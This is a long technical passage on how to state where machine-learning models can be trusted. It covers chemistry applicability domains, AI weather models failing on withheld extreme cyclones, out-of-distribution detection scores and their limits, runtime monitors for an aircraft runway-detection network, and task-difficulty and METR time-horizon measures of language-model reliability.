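The search also becomes harder as descriptive variables are added. If each of 20 variables has four possible cut-offs, and a condition can require a value above or below a cut-off, there are 160 possible conditions and about 670,000 combinations of three. With 200 variables, there are about 680 million combinations. No known algorithm finds the best rule quickly in every case, although the one Sutton and colleagues used is fast when there are few variables. With more candidate rules, more will also look good by chance, so the method needs more test data as well as more computing.

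### Domains that are not boxes

Sutton's rules define a single box, but a model may be accurate in two separate regions and poor in between. *A General Approach for Determining Applicability Domain of Machine Learning Models* (Schultz, Wang and colleagues, 2025) criticises methods that find only one continuous region, because they exclude good predictions elsewhere. It instead puts a cut-off on the density of the training data, which allows for separate regions.

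The cut-off depends on what counts as "inside", and Schultz and colleagues point out that no single definition is correct. They tried four: the material is chemically similar to the training data, the model's error on it is small, the typical error for a group of such materials is small, or the model's own error estimates are reliable for such a group. They measured group error relative to always predicting the average, so a value of 1 means the model does no better than that. For most of the data sets and models they tested, low density generally went with unfamiliar chemistry, large errors and unreliable error estimates. The density is easy to calculate, and users can choose a cut-off based on the error they are willing to accept. But a chemist can't read the resulting domain as a rule or see which property of a material puts it outside.

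Conformance constraints are a compromise between a box and a density. *Conformance Constraint Discovery* (Fariha, 2020) introduced them for tables of numerical data. They limit arithmetic combinations of columns rather than each column separately. For example, the patient who is 200 cm tall and weighs 45 kg passes separate limits on height and weight, but would fail a rule that height in centimetres minus weight in kilograms must be between 60 and 130, because the difference is 155. Engineers already use limits of this kind. The logarithm of Re is the logarithm of speed plus that of diameter minus that of viscosity, so a range for Re limits a combination of columns in a table of logarithms.

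Finding these constraints takes time proportional to the number of rows and to the cube of the number of columns. Fariha reports that the constraints reliably identify cases on which a model's output should not be trusted. However, the constraints describe the training data rather than the model's errors, so they don't come with an error figure as Sutton's rules do. With many columns, a constraint may be a weighted sum that a user can calculate but not interpret.

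### Withholding the strongest cyclones

None of these searches tests a model on events stronger than any in its training data. Researchers can do this by removing a known range of conditions from the data, retraining the model and testing it on what they removed. *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?* (Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues, 2025) reports such an experiment with FourCastNet, a neural network that predicts the state of the global atmosphere six hours ahead and repeats this step to forecast several days ahead. A gray swan is a physically possible event so rare that the training data contain no example of it.

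The team trained FourCastNet on five versions of a reconstruction of the world's weather from 1979 to 2015:

- the full data
- the data without any moment when air pressure at sea level fell below 988 hectopascals (hPa) anywhere in the tropics, which removed roughly all cyclones of Category 3 or higher
- the data with an equal number of other moments removed at random, as a control
- the data without strong cyclones in the western Pacific only
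- the data without strong cyclones in the North Atlantic only

Lower pressure means a stronger storm. The team trained five models on each version, 25 in all, and tested them on 20 cyclones from 2018 to 2023 whose pressure fell below 970 hPa, roughly Category 5.

The models trained on the full data or the random control predicted these storms fairly well, though they made them somewhat too weak. The models trained without strong cyclones failed to predict the storms' intensity. In their forecasts that began a day before a storm reached 988 hPa, strengthening slowed sharply near that value, and the predicted pressure barely went below 980 hPa. When a forecast began with a storm already stronger than any in their training data, these models predicted that it would weaken. They forecast Hurricane Lee in 2023 as a moderate Category 3 storm instead of a Category 5, and nothing in the output indicated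 a problem.

This failure wouldn't have shown up in a table of input ranges. In the forecasts that began early, the storm's pressure was still within the range of the tropical cyclones in the training data. Storms outside the tropics often reach even 970 hPa, and the team had left those in the data. The models couldn't apply what they had learned from those storms, probably because such storms draw their energy from temperature contrasts rather than from the heat released by condensing water vapour. A valid pressure range for this model would have to specify the type of storm, much as a range for Re applies only to a particular shape of channel.

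The failure didn't show up in the usual test scores either. All versions were about equally accurate for global weather, and the models trained without strong cyclones did as well as those trained on the full data at predicting weaker cyclones and the paths of strong ones. This is another case where models with similar test error have different domains of validity, and here the cause is known.

### Strong storms from elsewhere

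Models trained without strong cyclones from just one ocean basin did much better in that basin than models trained without any strong cyclones. They predicted that every test storm there would intensify, and many of their forecasts went well below 970 hPa. For three of 13 western Pacific storms, the models trained without that basin's strong cyclones did about as well as those trained on the full data. This test was demanding because the western Pacific accounted for about half of the removed data. *Tianmu-TC* (2026) reports further evidence of transfer between basins from a cyclone model that was trained only on western North Pacific storms but also predicted intensity well in the North Atlantic and South Pacific.

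In *Predicting regional gray swans via translocation*, Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2026) examine the storm that flooded Dubai in April 2024. Rainfall averaged over a 100 km wide box reached 60 mm in 12 hours, while the highest value for Dubai in the training data was 33 mm. Two AI weather models, GraphCast and AIFS, still predicted more than 50 mm five days ahead. The training data contained similar storms elsewhere in the Northern Hemisphere with as much rain or more. They call this kind of transfer from other regions translocation, as opposed to extrapolation from weaker events.

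To test whether those storms explained the success, the team trained GraphCast further on data in which they had capped rainfall from similar storms outside Dubai at 30 mm. Its forecast for Dubai fell to slightly above 30 mm, although it still predicted the winds and pressure correctly. This is good evidence that GraphCast applies what it learns elsewhere to Dubai. It is weaker evidence against extrapolation, because the altered data contained many such storms capped at 30 mm, which may have taught the model a ceiling. Removing the storms, as in the cyclone experiment, would have been a cleaner test, but retraining GraphCast from scratch was too expensive.

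A limit based on Dubai's own records would have been too strict, and one based on the whole hemisphere too generous. The highest rainfall from a storm of this type in the training data was 126 mm, but GraphCast predicted only 30 to 60 mm for the five heaviest such events in the test period, which had about 90 to 100 mm. This is partly because models trained to minimise average error tend to smooth out small, intense features.

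### Later tests on extremes

*Generated storm lifecycles fill the rare-event tail of short rainfall records* (Tsao, Chaney and colleagues, 2026) presents StormGen, a different kind of model that has had more success with withheld storms. StormGen generates many possible continuations of a storm from its first hours of rain. The team withheld the 96 storm periods in southeast Texas with the most extreme combinations of duration and peak rainfall, including Hurricane Harvey. For a typical withheld storm, 34% of the generated versions came within a factor of 1.25 of both its duration and its peak. That fraction did not fall steadily as the storms became more severe.

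This doesn't contradict the result for FourCastNet, because the tasks differ. The team instructed StormGen to produce an extreme storm, whereas FourCastNet had to predict that a storm would become extreme. StormGen's training data could also still include storms as long as the removed ones, or as intense, but none that were both. StormGen's success suggests that a model can produce new combinations of familiar features, but it is weaker evidence about whether a model can forecast a single quantity beyond its highest training value.

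Newer forecasting models have improved, though unevenly. *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?* (Chalumeau, Renard and colleagues, 2026) compares several with the physics-based forecasts of the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts. The AI model FGN predicted the storm's position better for about 90% of 41 cyclones in 2025, but it still underestimated peak winds. *Operational tropical cyclone forecasting with AI* describes WeatherNext Cyclones, a system that largely corrects this underestimate. It was trained on a dedicated cyclone database as well as general weather data, and it predicts intensity better than specialised regional models. This suggests that the right training data can extend a model's domain, but the study did not withhold strong storms from training, so it provides little evidence about extrapolation.

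FGN also did well on record heat in 2022. *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models on record breaking heat extremes* (Wessel, Spuler and colleagues, 2026) counted how often a record temperature exceeded every forecast in a set of alternative forecasts. Depending on how far ahead the forecasts were made, this happened for 39% to 45% of records with the European Centre's physics-based forecasts and 9% to 17% with FGN. These were records for a particular place, month and time of day, so many of the temperatures would have been ordinary somewhere else. The result therefore fits the Dubai findings and doesn't show that the model can predict heat unlike any in its training data.

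An earlier comparison by Zhang and colleagues found that physics-based models were better at predicting record-breaking weather. In *Can We Trust Evaluations of AI Weather Forecasts for Extremes?*, Biegert, Zhang and colleagues (2026) traced much of the disagreement over which models do better to the choice of score. In their tests, which used single forecasts rather than sets of forecasts, the physics-based model usually did best on scores that counted only the cases where a record occurred. AI models generally did better on scores that also penalised false alarms. They missed more records than the physics-based model but raised fewer false alarms.

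Storm forecasters can use a domain of validity only if its conditions refer to quantities they can measure when they make the forecast, such as a storm's current pressure and location. An error measured only on storms that became Category 5 applies to a group that forecasters can't identify in advance.

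## Detecting inputs unlike the training data

For photographs, nobody has found a short list of measurable quantities whose ranges could define a model's domain of validity. Developers can instead score each input automatically as it arrives and set a threshold beyond which users should not trust the model's output. Out-of-distribution (OOD) detection uses such scores to flag inputs from a different population than the training data. Users don't have to measure anything, but they can't know in advance which inputs will pass.

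An input can be unfamiliar because of covariate shift or semantic shift. Under covariate shift, the input looks different from the training data but still belongs to a class the model has a label for, such as a blurred X-ray that shows pneumonia. The model may still classify it correctly. Under semantic shift, the input belongs to a class the model has no label for, such as a photograph of a cat given to a pneumonia detector, so any label the model assigns is wrong.

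### Three scores

A classifier reduces an image to a list of features and then to one number per class, called a logit. The softmax function turns the logits z₁ to z_K into probabilities that add up to 1:

p_k = e^(z_k) / Σ e^(z_j)

Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016), in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, proposed the simplest score, which is the highest probability the classifier assigns to any class. A low score suggests that the input is unfamiliar or that the model is about to make a mistake, and they tested it for detecting both. They also warned against treating the score as a direct measure of confidence, because a network trained on handwritten digits assigned its predicted class an average probability of 91% when given random noise.

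*Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection* (2020) uses the energy instead, which is lower for familiar inputs:

E = −log Σ e^(z_j)

Softmax probabilities depend only on the differences between logits, whereas the energy also depends on their overall size.

The Mahalanobis distance uses the features. It measures how far an input's features h are from the average features μ_c of the nearest class, allowing for the spread of the training data:

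d² = min over classes c of (h − μ_c)ᵀ S⁻¹ (h − μ_c)

S is the covariance matrix, which records how much each feature varies and which features vary together. Leverage, which chemists use, is nearly the same measure of distance, taken from the centre of the whole training set.

As an example, suppose a pneumonia detector has only two features, which vary independently with standard deviations of 2 and 0.5. Its pneumonia X-rays have average features of (4, 1), and this is the nearest class average for both of the following images:

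| | X-ray with pneumonia | Photograph of a cat |
|---|---|---|
| Logits for pneumonia and healthy | 9 and 4 | 3 and −2 |
| Maximum softmax probability | 99.3% | 99.3% |
| Energy | −9.01 | −3.01 |
| Features | (6, 1.5) | (4, 3) |
| Mahalanobis distance | 1.4 | 4.0 |

The two logits differ by 5 for both images, so the images have the same softmax score, but their energies differ. Both images are about 2 units from the class average in ordinary distance, but the cat's distance is all along the second feature, where 2 units is four standard deviations. *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection* shows two real photographs, one familiar and one unfamiliar, with similar softmax scores (1.0 and 0.99) but different energies (−11.19 and −7.11).

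A common choice of threshold lets 95% of familiar test images pass. The developer can set it without any unfamiliar images, and the rank argument behind conformal prediction guarantees the rate for new images that are exchangeable with those used to set the threshold. But the threshold doesn't limit how many unfamiliar images also pass.

### How researchers test detectors

Researchers usually build a benchmark by treating the training dataset's own test images as familiar and taking unfamiliar ones from another dataset. For a network trained on CIFAR-10, which contains small photographs of ten kinds of animals and vehicles, the unfamiliar images might be house numbers. Some researchers instead leave a few classes out of training, or blur, brighten or otherwise corrupt the test images.

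The most common measure is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It equals the probability that a random familiar image gets a higher familiarity score than a random unfamiliar one, with ties counting as half. If three familiar images score 5, 7 and 9 and two unfamiliar ones score 4 and 6, the familiar image scores higher in five of the six pairs, so the AUROC is 83%. Guessing gives 50%. Another measure, FPR@95, is the share of unfamiliar images accepted as familiar when the threshold accepts 95% of familiar ones. Guessing gives 95%, and lower is better.

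Even the earliest detector did well when measured by AUROC. Hendrycks and Gimpel reported an AUROC of 95% for telling CIFAR-10 images from photographs of scenes. It was 90% even for telling digits from noise, because most digits had a higher softmax score than the noise. The detector did worse when the new inputs differed less from the training data. For a part-of-speech tagger trained on the Wall Street Journal, the AUROC was 80% with words from tweets and 61% with words from blogs, whose style is closer to a newspaper's.

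Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) report worse detection results for newer models in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*. They tested 14 networks, using the 1,000 classes of the ImageNet photograph collection as the familiar population. The unfamiliar images were textures, photographs of species from iNaturalist, and ImageNet-OOD, a set of photographs from outside those 1,000 classes. The softmax score had an average FPR@95 of 66.5%, and the energy score and two related scores also averaged over 60%. If 1% of a system's inputs were unfamiliar, a detector with the softmax score's average FPR@95 would raise about 34 correct alarms and 495 false ones in 10,000 inputs. Newer methods have not clearly displaced the softmax score, which Li, Lu and colleagues describe as still highly competitive.

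They also tested BART, a language model trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another. On sentences taken from image captions, its FPR@95 was about 95%, no better than guessing. However, the task and the possible answers were the same as in training, so BART may have answered many of these correctly, and failing to flag an input does no harm when the output is right.

### Why uncertainty and distance can mislead

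Li and colleagues argue that detection is poor because the scores don't measure whether an input comes from a different population than the training data. Softmax and energy scores reflect how unsure a model is about which of its known classes to choose, and the Mahalanobis distance reflects how unusual an input's features are.

In one experiment, a network trained on CIFAR-10's airplanes, cats and trucks classified those three classes with 95% accuracy. When it was then given dogs, the Mahalanobis distance separated them from the familiar images with an AUROC of only 0.537. The network could tell cats from airplanes and trucks without features that distinguish cats from dogs. It had not learned such features, so its features for dogs almost entirely overlapped with those for cats. Another network, trained on cars and trucks, classified dogs as trucks with about the same confidence as it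 classified real trucks.

Networks trained on all of ImageNet have richer features, so the team measured how much of the problem remains for them. For each of four networks, they trained a linear classifier to separate the features of ImageNet photographs from those of an unfamiliar collection. They call this classifier an oracle because it learns from examples of the unfamiliar images, which a real detector doesn't have. On the harder collections, the oracle still could not clearly separate the two. Its AUROC on ImageNet-OOD was below 95% even with features from a much larger network trained on internet-scale data.

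The team goes too far in calling the oracle's remaining error irreducible, since a non-linear classifier might separate features that a linear one cannot. But detectors in practice do much worse than the oracle, and much of the gap comes from features irrelevant to the difference between the two collections. When the team kept only the 32 to 256 directions in feature space that worked best for a given unfamiliar collection, the Mahalanobis AUROC rose by more than 10 percentage points on average. The directions that worked best for ImageNet-OOD made detection of textures and iNaturalist species worse, at least for the network shown. A developer therefore can't choose the right directions without knowing what the unfamiliar inputs will be.

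A model's uncertainty can be high for familiar inputs and low for unfamiliar ones. Some ImageNet photographs show objects from several classes, which gives a model good reason to be unsure of the label. Uncertainty scores separated those photographs from ImageNet-OOD with an AUROC of only about 0.6. Images of stripes, which belong to none of ImageNet's 1,000 classes, got scores that looked just like those of familiar photographs.

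### Attempted repairs

In a method called outlier exposure, developers train the model to be unsure about a collection of other images. For a network trained on CIFAR-10, this improved detection of most new classes but lowered accuracy on altered images of the original classes (covariate shift) by more than 10%.

Developers can also add a class for "anything else". Li and colleagues trained a network to recognise keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as examples of anything else. The network rejected bottles and cans, which resemble cups, but was poor at rejecting hamsters and mice, which are closer to keyboards and porcupines.

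Disagreement among the models in an ensemble did well in comparisons of applicability domains, but it shrinks as training data accumulate, even if unfamiliar inputs remain just as common. In a small experiment with a related method, detection got worse as the training set grew.

A more direct approach is to estimate how common each input is in the familiar population and flag the rare ones. Li and colleagues show with a simple example how this can fail. Familiar values follow a normal distribution with a mean of 0, unfamiliar ones have a mean of 2, and both have a standard deviation of 1. A perfect model of the familiar population flags values far from 0 on either side, which gives an AUROC of 86%. Flagging only high values gives 92%, because very few unfamiliar values are negative, but the developer would have to know on which side the unfamiliar values lie. A more accurate model of the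 training data can therefore be a worse detector. With ImageNet features, too, the team found that detection improved steadily as they made their model of the familiar features less accurate.

### What familiar data alone can teach

The training data contain no information about what the unfamiliar inputs will be, which is a difficulty for all the repairs. Fang, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?*, proved theorems about how much this matters. They call detection learnable if some algorithm, given enough familiar data, gets as close as desired to the best available detector for every pair of familiar and unfamiliar populations under consideration.

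No algorithm can learn to detect unfamiliar inputs for every possible pair of familiar and unfamiliar populations. Suppose some X-rays could come from either population. A detector should accept them if unfamiliar cases are rare and flag them if unfamiliar cases are common. The familiar data are the same in both situations, so an algorithm can't learn from them which rule to use.

Detection can be unlearnable even when the two populations share no inputs. For fully connected networks, a basic type, the team proved that detection in this case is learnable only if the number of possible inputs is finite. Digital images meet this condition, but an image with 50,176 pixels and 256 brightness levels has 256^50,176 possible versions, so the result is of little practical use. A longer version, *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* (2024), proves similar limits for AUROC. The team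 concludes that nobody should expect one detector to work everywhere.

*A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection* (Garov and Chaudhuri, 2025) strengthened the negative result and also identified assumptions that make detection possible. Detection can be impossible even if familiar and unfamiliar inputs never overlap and any type of detector is allowed. But if the developer knows that unfamiliar inputs are always more than some distance τ from familiar ones, the detector can accept every input within τ of a training example and reject the rest. This detector never accepts an unfamiliar input, and it wrongly rejects fewer familiar ones as the training data grow.

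This is close to the chemists' nearest-neighbour domain, with a cut-off that follows from an assumption about the world that can easily be false. For example, dogs and cats overlapped in the features of the airplane, cat and truck network, so there was no gap. Garov and Chaudhuri suggest that detectors may do well on benchmarks partly because the benchmark populations have convenient properties of this kind.

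### Judging a detector by the model's errors

Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022), in *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, argue that a detector should reject a model's wrong outputs and accept its correct ones, wherever the inputs come from. They call this out-of-model-scope detection. *Can we Defend Against the Unknown?* (2024), a study of how to choose detector thresholds, also treats wrong outputs as what a detector should reject.

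Judging a detector by whether it flags the inputs a network misclassifies avoids having to define "unfamiliar". When Guérin and colleagues brightened CIFAR-10 photographs by a factor of 2, a network's accuracy fell from 94% to 80%. People can disagree about whether the brightened photographs belong to a new population, but they can usually check whether the network classified each one correctly.

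The team also simulated a perfect detector of unfamiliar images, using the known source of each image, on 54 combinations of network and test set. When the unfamiliar images belonged to new classes, this detector typically missed more than 7% of the network's errors, because those errors were on familiar images. With corrupted images, it missed a larger share and also rejected many correct outputs.

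Even the 7% figure understates the problem for a system that rarely receives unfamiliar inputs. Suppose a network is wrong on 6% of familiar images and on all unfamiliar ones. In a test with 10,000 of each, a detector that perfectly separates familiar from unfamiliar images catches 10,000 of the 10,600 errors, or 94%. If only 100 of 10,000 images are unfamiliar, the same detector catches 100 of 694 errors, or 14%.

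Judging detectors by how well they flag the model's errors addresses part of the criticism from Li and colleagues, because uncertainty predicts errors better than it predicts where an input came from. Hendrycks and Gimpel found that the softmax score separated right from wrong answers with an AUROC of 93% on CIFAR-10 and 87% on CIFAR-100, a harder dataset with 100 classes. By this standard, it is also reasonable to flag a photograph that shows two objects if the model is likely to choose the wrong label.

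Testing whether a detector flags a model's errors, instead of whether it flags inputs from outside the training data, doesn't help with new classes. A network trained to classify only airplanes, cats and trucks misclassifies every dog. If its features don't separate dogs from cats, a detector that uses those features can't identify these errors any better than it can identify dogs as a new class. The test also requires labelled cases from the conditions of use, which are scarce when the conditions are new, and developers would have to repeat it after retraining the model.

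### The detector as an alarm

A detector can supplement written limits. Hodge, Paterson and Habli (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems*, describe a process in which engineers write the operational design domain, the conditions in which the system is designed to work, into the specification. The safety claims apply only within this domain. Detectors warn when the system leaves the domain or reaches a part of it that the model doesn't cover. For a traffic-sign reader built for European cars, a Chinese sign is outside the domain, while a European sign that appears in only a few training photographs is inside it, but the model may not have learned it.

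Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, tested such an arrangement on a network that finds the runway in camera images during landing. Its written limits are much like a handbook entry:

- 0.08 to 3 nautical miles from the runway, measured along the track
- a descent path between 2.2° and 3.8°, and at most 4° to either side
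- roll and yaw of at most 10° either way, and pitch between −8° and 0°
- a single runway with distinctive markings, fully visible in the image
- clear daylight without fog, rain or other bad weather

The team used three checks. One compares the aircraft's position and attitude with the written limits. Another tests whether an image's brightness, colour saturation, entropy (a measure of disorder) and number of edges are within their usual ranges in the training images. The last looks for unusual values inside the network. On 2,212 synthetic images of 79 runways that were not in the training data, the network made errors on 20.2%, by a strict standard for locating the runway. The team's results imply the following:

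| Check | Images rejected | Share of errors caught | Error rate on accepted images |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 0% | 20.2% |
| Position and attitude | 20.5% | 23% | 19.6% |
| Image properties | 19.1% | 20% | 19.9% |
| Values inside the network | 10.6% | 20% | 18.1% |
| All three | 40.8% | 48% | 17.7% |

Dario and colleagues emphasise that the three checks together caught about half the errors, but the checks also rejected 41% of the images. Rejecting that many at random would have caught about 41% of the errors. The network was almost as accurate outside the position and attitude limits as inside them. Those limits describe a normal landing approach, whereas Sutton and colleagues derived their domains for metal oxides from a model's measured errors. Dario and colleagues conclude that such monitors still reject too many good images for use in safety-critical systems.

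A further experiment with artificially corrupted images is a better test of the checks as alarms. The written limits exclude fog, but the position and attitude check can't detect it. The image-properties check flagged 40% of images with light fog, 79% with medium fog and 95% with heavy fog, compared with 19% of the original images. The network still found the runway in 71% of the heavy-fog images, so most of these flags would be false alarms if the check were meant to catch the network's errors. A detector of origin is still suitable for enforcing a written limit such as the exclusion of fog, because every flag on a foggy image is then correct, although this one would also reject about a fifth of the images from ordinary landings.

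The same check failed on images with a medium level of frosted blur. It flagged 19% of them, the same share as for the original images, even though the network's error rate had nearly doubled to 39%. The check inside the network flagged 17%, so it missed most of these errors too.

*Mechanistic Interpretability for Learning Assurance of a Vision-Based Landing System* (2026) proposes a more specific internal check, which would discard a prediction if the network's internal representation lacked the features its predictions normally rely on. The aim is to catch images that look normal and produce a confident output even though those features are missing. Before a specification could rely on this check, developers would have to measure how many errors the network still makes on the images the check accepts.

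## Whether a range can be stated for general-purpose language models

Developers of general-purpose language models, such as GPT, Claude and Gemini, disclose little about their training data, so people outside the company usually can't measure how far a request is from that data. By contrast, a detector for photographs can compare each new image with a known training set.

The requests can also be any text. Models read text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. With 100,000 possible tokens, a request of only 100 tokens has 10^500 possible versions. Dimensional analysis reduces the conditions of pipe flow to two or three numbers, but no known argument does this for requests to a language model. A language model may also add numbers, write software and summarise contracts, with a different error rate for each, whereas a pneumonia detector does one job and has one kind of error to report.

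Researchers have therefore tried to define the range by the task instead of the text. They have considered how hard the task is for people, which abilities it demands, and how long a person would need to do it.

### Difficulty for people

The simplest limit would be a level of difficulty below which a model makes no mistakes. People assume something similar about each other, for example that anyone who can solve differential equations can add two small numbers. Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues looked for such a level in 32 models: ten GPT models up to GPT-4, ten LLaMA models and twelve BLOOM models (*Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable*, *Nature*, 2024). The tasks were addition, anagrams, questions about the location of cities, science questions, and rearranging information in a text. For each task they used a measure of difficulty for people, such as the number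 of carries in an addition or letters in an anagram.

The models generally did better on tasks that people found easy. But the team found no level of difficulty at which the larger, more heavily trained models made no errors, or at which people checking the answers reliably noticed the errors. Models of that period could often add 50-digit numbers, yet sometimes got 3,913 + 92 wrong. The earlier models often avoided questions they couldn't answer, while the later ones tended to give plausible wrong answers.

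All 32 models are now several generations old. Zhou and colleagues later collected dozens of similar failures from o1-preview, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and other models released in 2024, but these anecdotes don't give an error rate. Better evidence comes from METR, which tests how well AI systems carry out long tasks. METR (2026) reports that language models still occasionally fail tasks that should be very easy for them, often enough to distort the curves it fits to their results. Models have become far more capable since 2024, but no level of difficulty has appeared at which they make no errors.

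Requiring a level of difficulty at which a model makes no errors is stricter than the standard engineers apply to their formulas. The Dittus-Boelter equation, for example, can be wrong by 25% inside its range. A known error rate at each level of difficulty would be enough. But a single scale of difficulty would combine questions that are hard for different reasons, such as requiring obscure knowledge, long reasoning or careful reading, and a model may be good at one of these and bad at another.

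### A scale for each demand

*General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues, 2025) replaced the single scale with 18. Eleven cover abilities such as logical reasoning, verbal comprehension and modelling what other people believe. Five cover areas of knowledge. The last two cover the volume of the task and how atypical it is, which matters because a model may have seen common questions during training. Each scale has a written rubric with levels from 0 to 5 or more. For example, a well-known puzzle asks where Sally will look for a marble that Anne moved while Sally was away. The puzzle might rate 4 for modelling what other people believe but 0 for quantitative reasoning.

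A language model applied the rubrics to 16,108 questions from 63 tasks, producing 289,944 ratings. The team then ran 15 language models on the questions and estimated each model's ability on each scale, defined as the level of demand at which it succeeds half the time. In their simplest example, a model has abilities of 1, 2, 4 and 2 on four scales, and a question demands 0, 4, 1 and 0. The model is predicted to fail because the question demands 4 on the second scale, where the model's ability is 2.

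This is the closest thing to a handbook table for language models. A person can read the rubrics and rate a question before the model answers it, and the comparison shows which demand puts the question out of range. An average score has neither advantage. DeepSeek-R1 scored 79.8% on a mathematics competition, but Zhou and colleagues point out that this figure is almost no help in predicting whether the model will solve a particular problem, even one known to be very easy.

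The team trained a second model, called an assessor, to estimate from a question's ratings how likely a language model is to answer it correctly. They added a nineteenth rating for how hard the answer is to guess, because a model can get a multiple-choice question right by luck. Microsoft Research, where several of them work, reported that the predictions were about 88% accurate for GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 405B. That figure is hard to judge alone, because always predicting success would be 80% accurate for a model that answers 80% of the questions correctly. A more informative result is that the assessor predicted better than assessors that used the raw text of the questions, and its advantage was greatest on tasks and benchmarks left out of its training.

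The ratings probably capture something that carries over to new tasks, which matters more for a domain of validity than accuracy on familiar ones. But the new tasks were also benchmark questions with gradable answers. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that benchmarks are a narrow form of evaluation, and they leave interactive work for later. The ratings also come from a language model whose reliability on unusual questions is uncertain, although the team found that its ratings agreed well with human ones.

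A follow-up, *Scales++* (2025), uses 16 of the scales to choose a small set of test questions that can stand in for a full benchmark. This reduces the testing needed to estimate a model's average score, but it doesn't show users which requests are safe.

### Task length

METR uses a single variable that needs no rubric, the time a skilled person takes to complete a task. A model's time horizon is the task length, measured this way, at which the model is expected to succeed half the time. Models usually finish much faster than a person would.

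Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report METR's figures for November 2026 in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. Public models reach horizons of up to 27 hours on a new set of harder tasks with checkable answers, mostly in software. The best horizon was about an hour in March 2025, and horizons are now doubling about every 3.6 months.

Few users would hand over work that fails half the time. To find the length at which a model is more reliable, METR fits a logistic curve to its successes and failures. With lengths counted in doublings, the curve is

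ln(p / (1 − p)) = s × log₂(h / t)

where p is the chance of success on a task of length t, h is the time horizon, and s is the slope, which sets how quickly success becomes more likely as tasks get shorter. (METR's own formula uses natural logarithms throughout, which turns a slope of 0.6 into 0.87.)

If a model's 50% horizon is 27 hours and the slope is assumed to be 0.6, the model should succeed 80% of the time on tasks of about 5.4 hours. The odds at 80% success are 4 to 1, and ln 4 is 1.39. Dividing by 0.6 gives 2.31, so the task has to be 2.31 halvings shorter than 27 hours, a factor of about 5. At 99% success the odds are 99 to 1, and the same steps give 7.66 halvings, a factor of about 200, which reduces the task length to about 8 minutes.

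Dividing the horizon by 5 or 200 resembles applying a safety factor. The model can sometimes do tasks of 27 hours, and the user stays well below that to allow for variation. The size of the factor depends heavily on the slope, however:

| Slope | 80% length | 90% length | 99% length |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 2.4 hours | 36 minutes | 34 seconds |
| 0.6 | 5.4 hours | 2.1 hours | 8 minutes |
| 0.8 | 8.1 hours | 4 hours | 30 minutes |

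The slope therefore has to be measured for each model. *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025) quotes METR's figures for GPT-5 as 2 hours 17 minutes at 50% success and 25 minutes at 80%, which implies a slope of about 0.56.

The range of task lengths that a model can handle reliably is difficult to measure, because a few failures on easy tasks can change the estimate. METR's standard fit gave Claude Opus 4.6 a 50% horizon of 12 hours, meaning that it was predicted to succeed half the time on tasks of that length. When METR refitted the curve as if the model had succeeded on every task shorter than 15 minutes, the 50% horizon dropped to 9 hours, but the 80% horizon nearly doubled, to over 2 hours. Those figures imply that the curve's slope rose from about 0.4 to about 0.65. For a model with a 50% horizon of 27 hours, the same change in slope would raise the 99% horizon from about half a minute to more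 than 10 minutes.

### The 99% length is an extrapolation

METR publishes task lengths for 50% and 80% success but not for 99%. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that a 99% figure would require many more tasks, and very short ones, and that a few broken tasks could distort it. By the same arithmetic as for an A-basis strength value, showing with 95% confidence that a model succeeds on 99% of 8-minute tasks would require it to complete 299 separate tasks of about that length without a failure. METR's older test set has about 230 tasks, ranging in length from one second to more than 20 hours.

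The 8-minute figure in the example therefore depends on the logistic curve having the right shape far from its middle. There are at least two reasons to doubt this. One is that the curve approaches 100% success as tasks get shorter, while real models sometimes fail trivial tasks. METR tried a version that levels off at 99.5%, which would cut the 99% length in the example from 8 minutes to under 4. A model that failed one task in 50 regardless of length would have no 99% length, because its success rate would never exceed 98%.

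The second reason is that shorter tasks may not be much easier for a model. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. Difficulty for AI was nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes and rose fairly steadily elsewhere. In the example, the logistic curve gives 97% success at 30 minutes. If that figure is right and the new tasks have the same flat region, success at 8 minutes would also be close to 97%, and the model would fail about three times as often as the curve predicts.

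A partial factor in a structural code is also based on an assumed distribution, but engineers know much about how steel and loads vary. For language models, it is safer to quote an 80% length, which lies within the tested range, and to test directly for anything stricter.

### Task length as a measurable condition

A user can measure Re beforehand but has to estimate task length, because nobody knows how long a person would take over a task until someone has done it. METR compared its own researchers' estimates with measured times and found that 80% of the estimates were within a factor of 4. If a user is wrong by that factor and judges a task to be 5.4 hours long when it would take 21.6, the chance of success in the example drops from 80% to 55%.

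METR's horizons depend on similar estimates and on how quickly a small number of people worked. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) calculated that a systematic error as large as the usual difference between two people would move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. A 27-hour horizon could then be anywhere from 12 to 62 hours. The rate of doubling is much more certain, because the same error affects all the models.

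Success also depends heavily on things other than task length. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks of 90 minutes to 3 hours, it succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Some property other than length must separate the first group from the second. If that property could be measured, it would define a far more useful domain for the model than the horizon does. A search like the one Sutton and colleagues ran on metal oxides would be one way to look for it.

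A stated range would also have to list some other known conditions. METR's tasks are mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. They are self-contained, and a computer can grade them. The people who set the times were skilled but new to the project, so a two-hour task is one that would take a freelancer two hours, and an employee who knows the code might need much less time. METR expects horizons across all economically valuable work to differ by several orders of magnitude.

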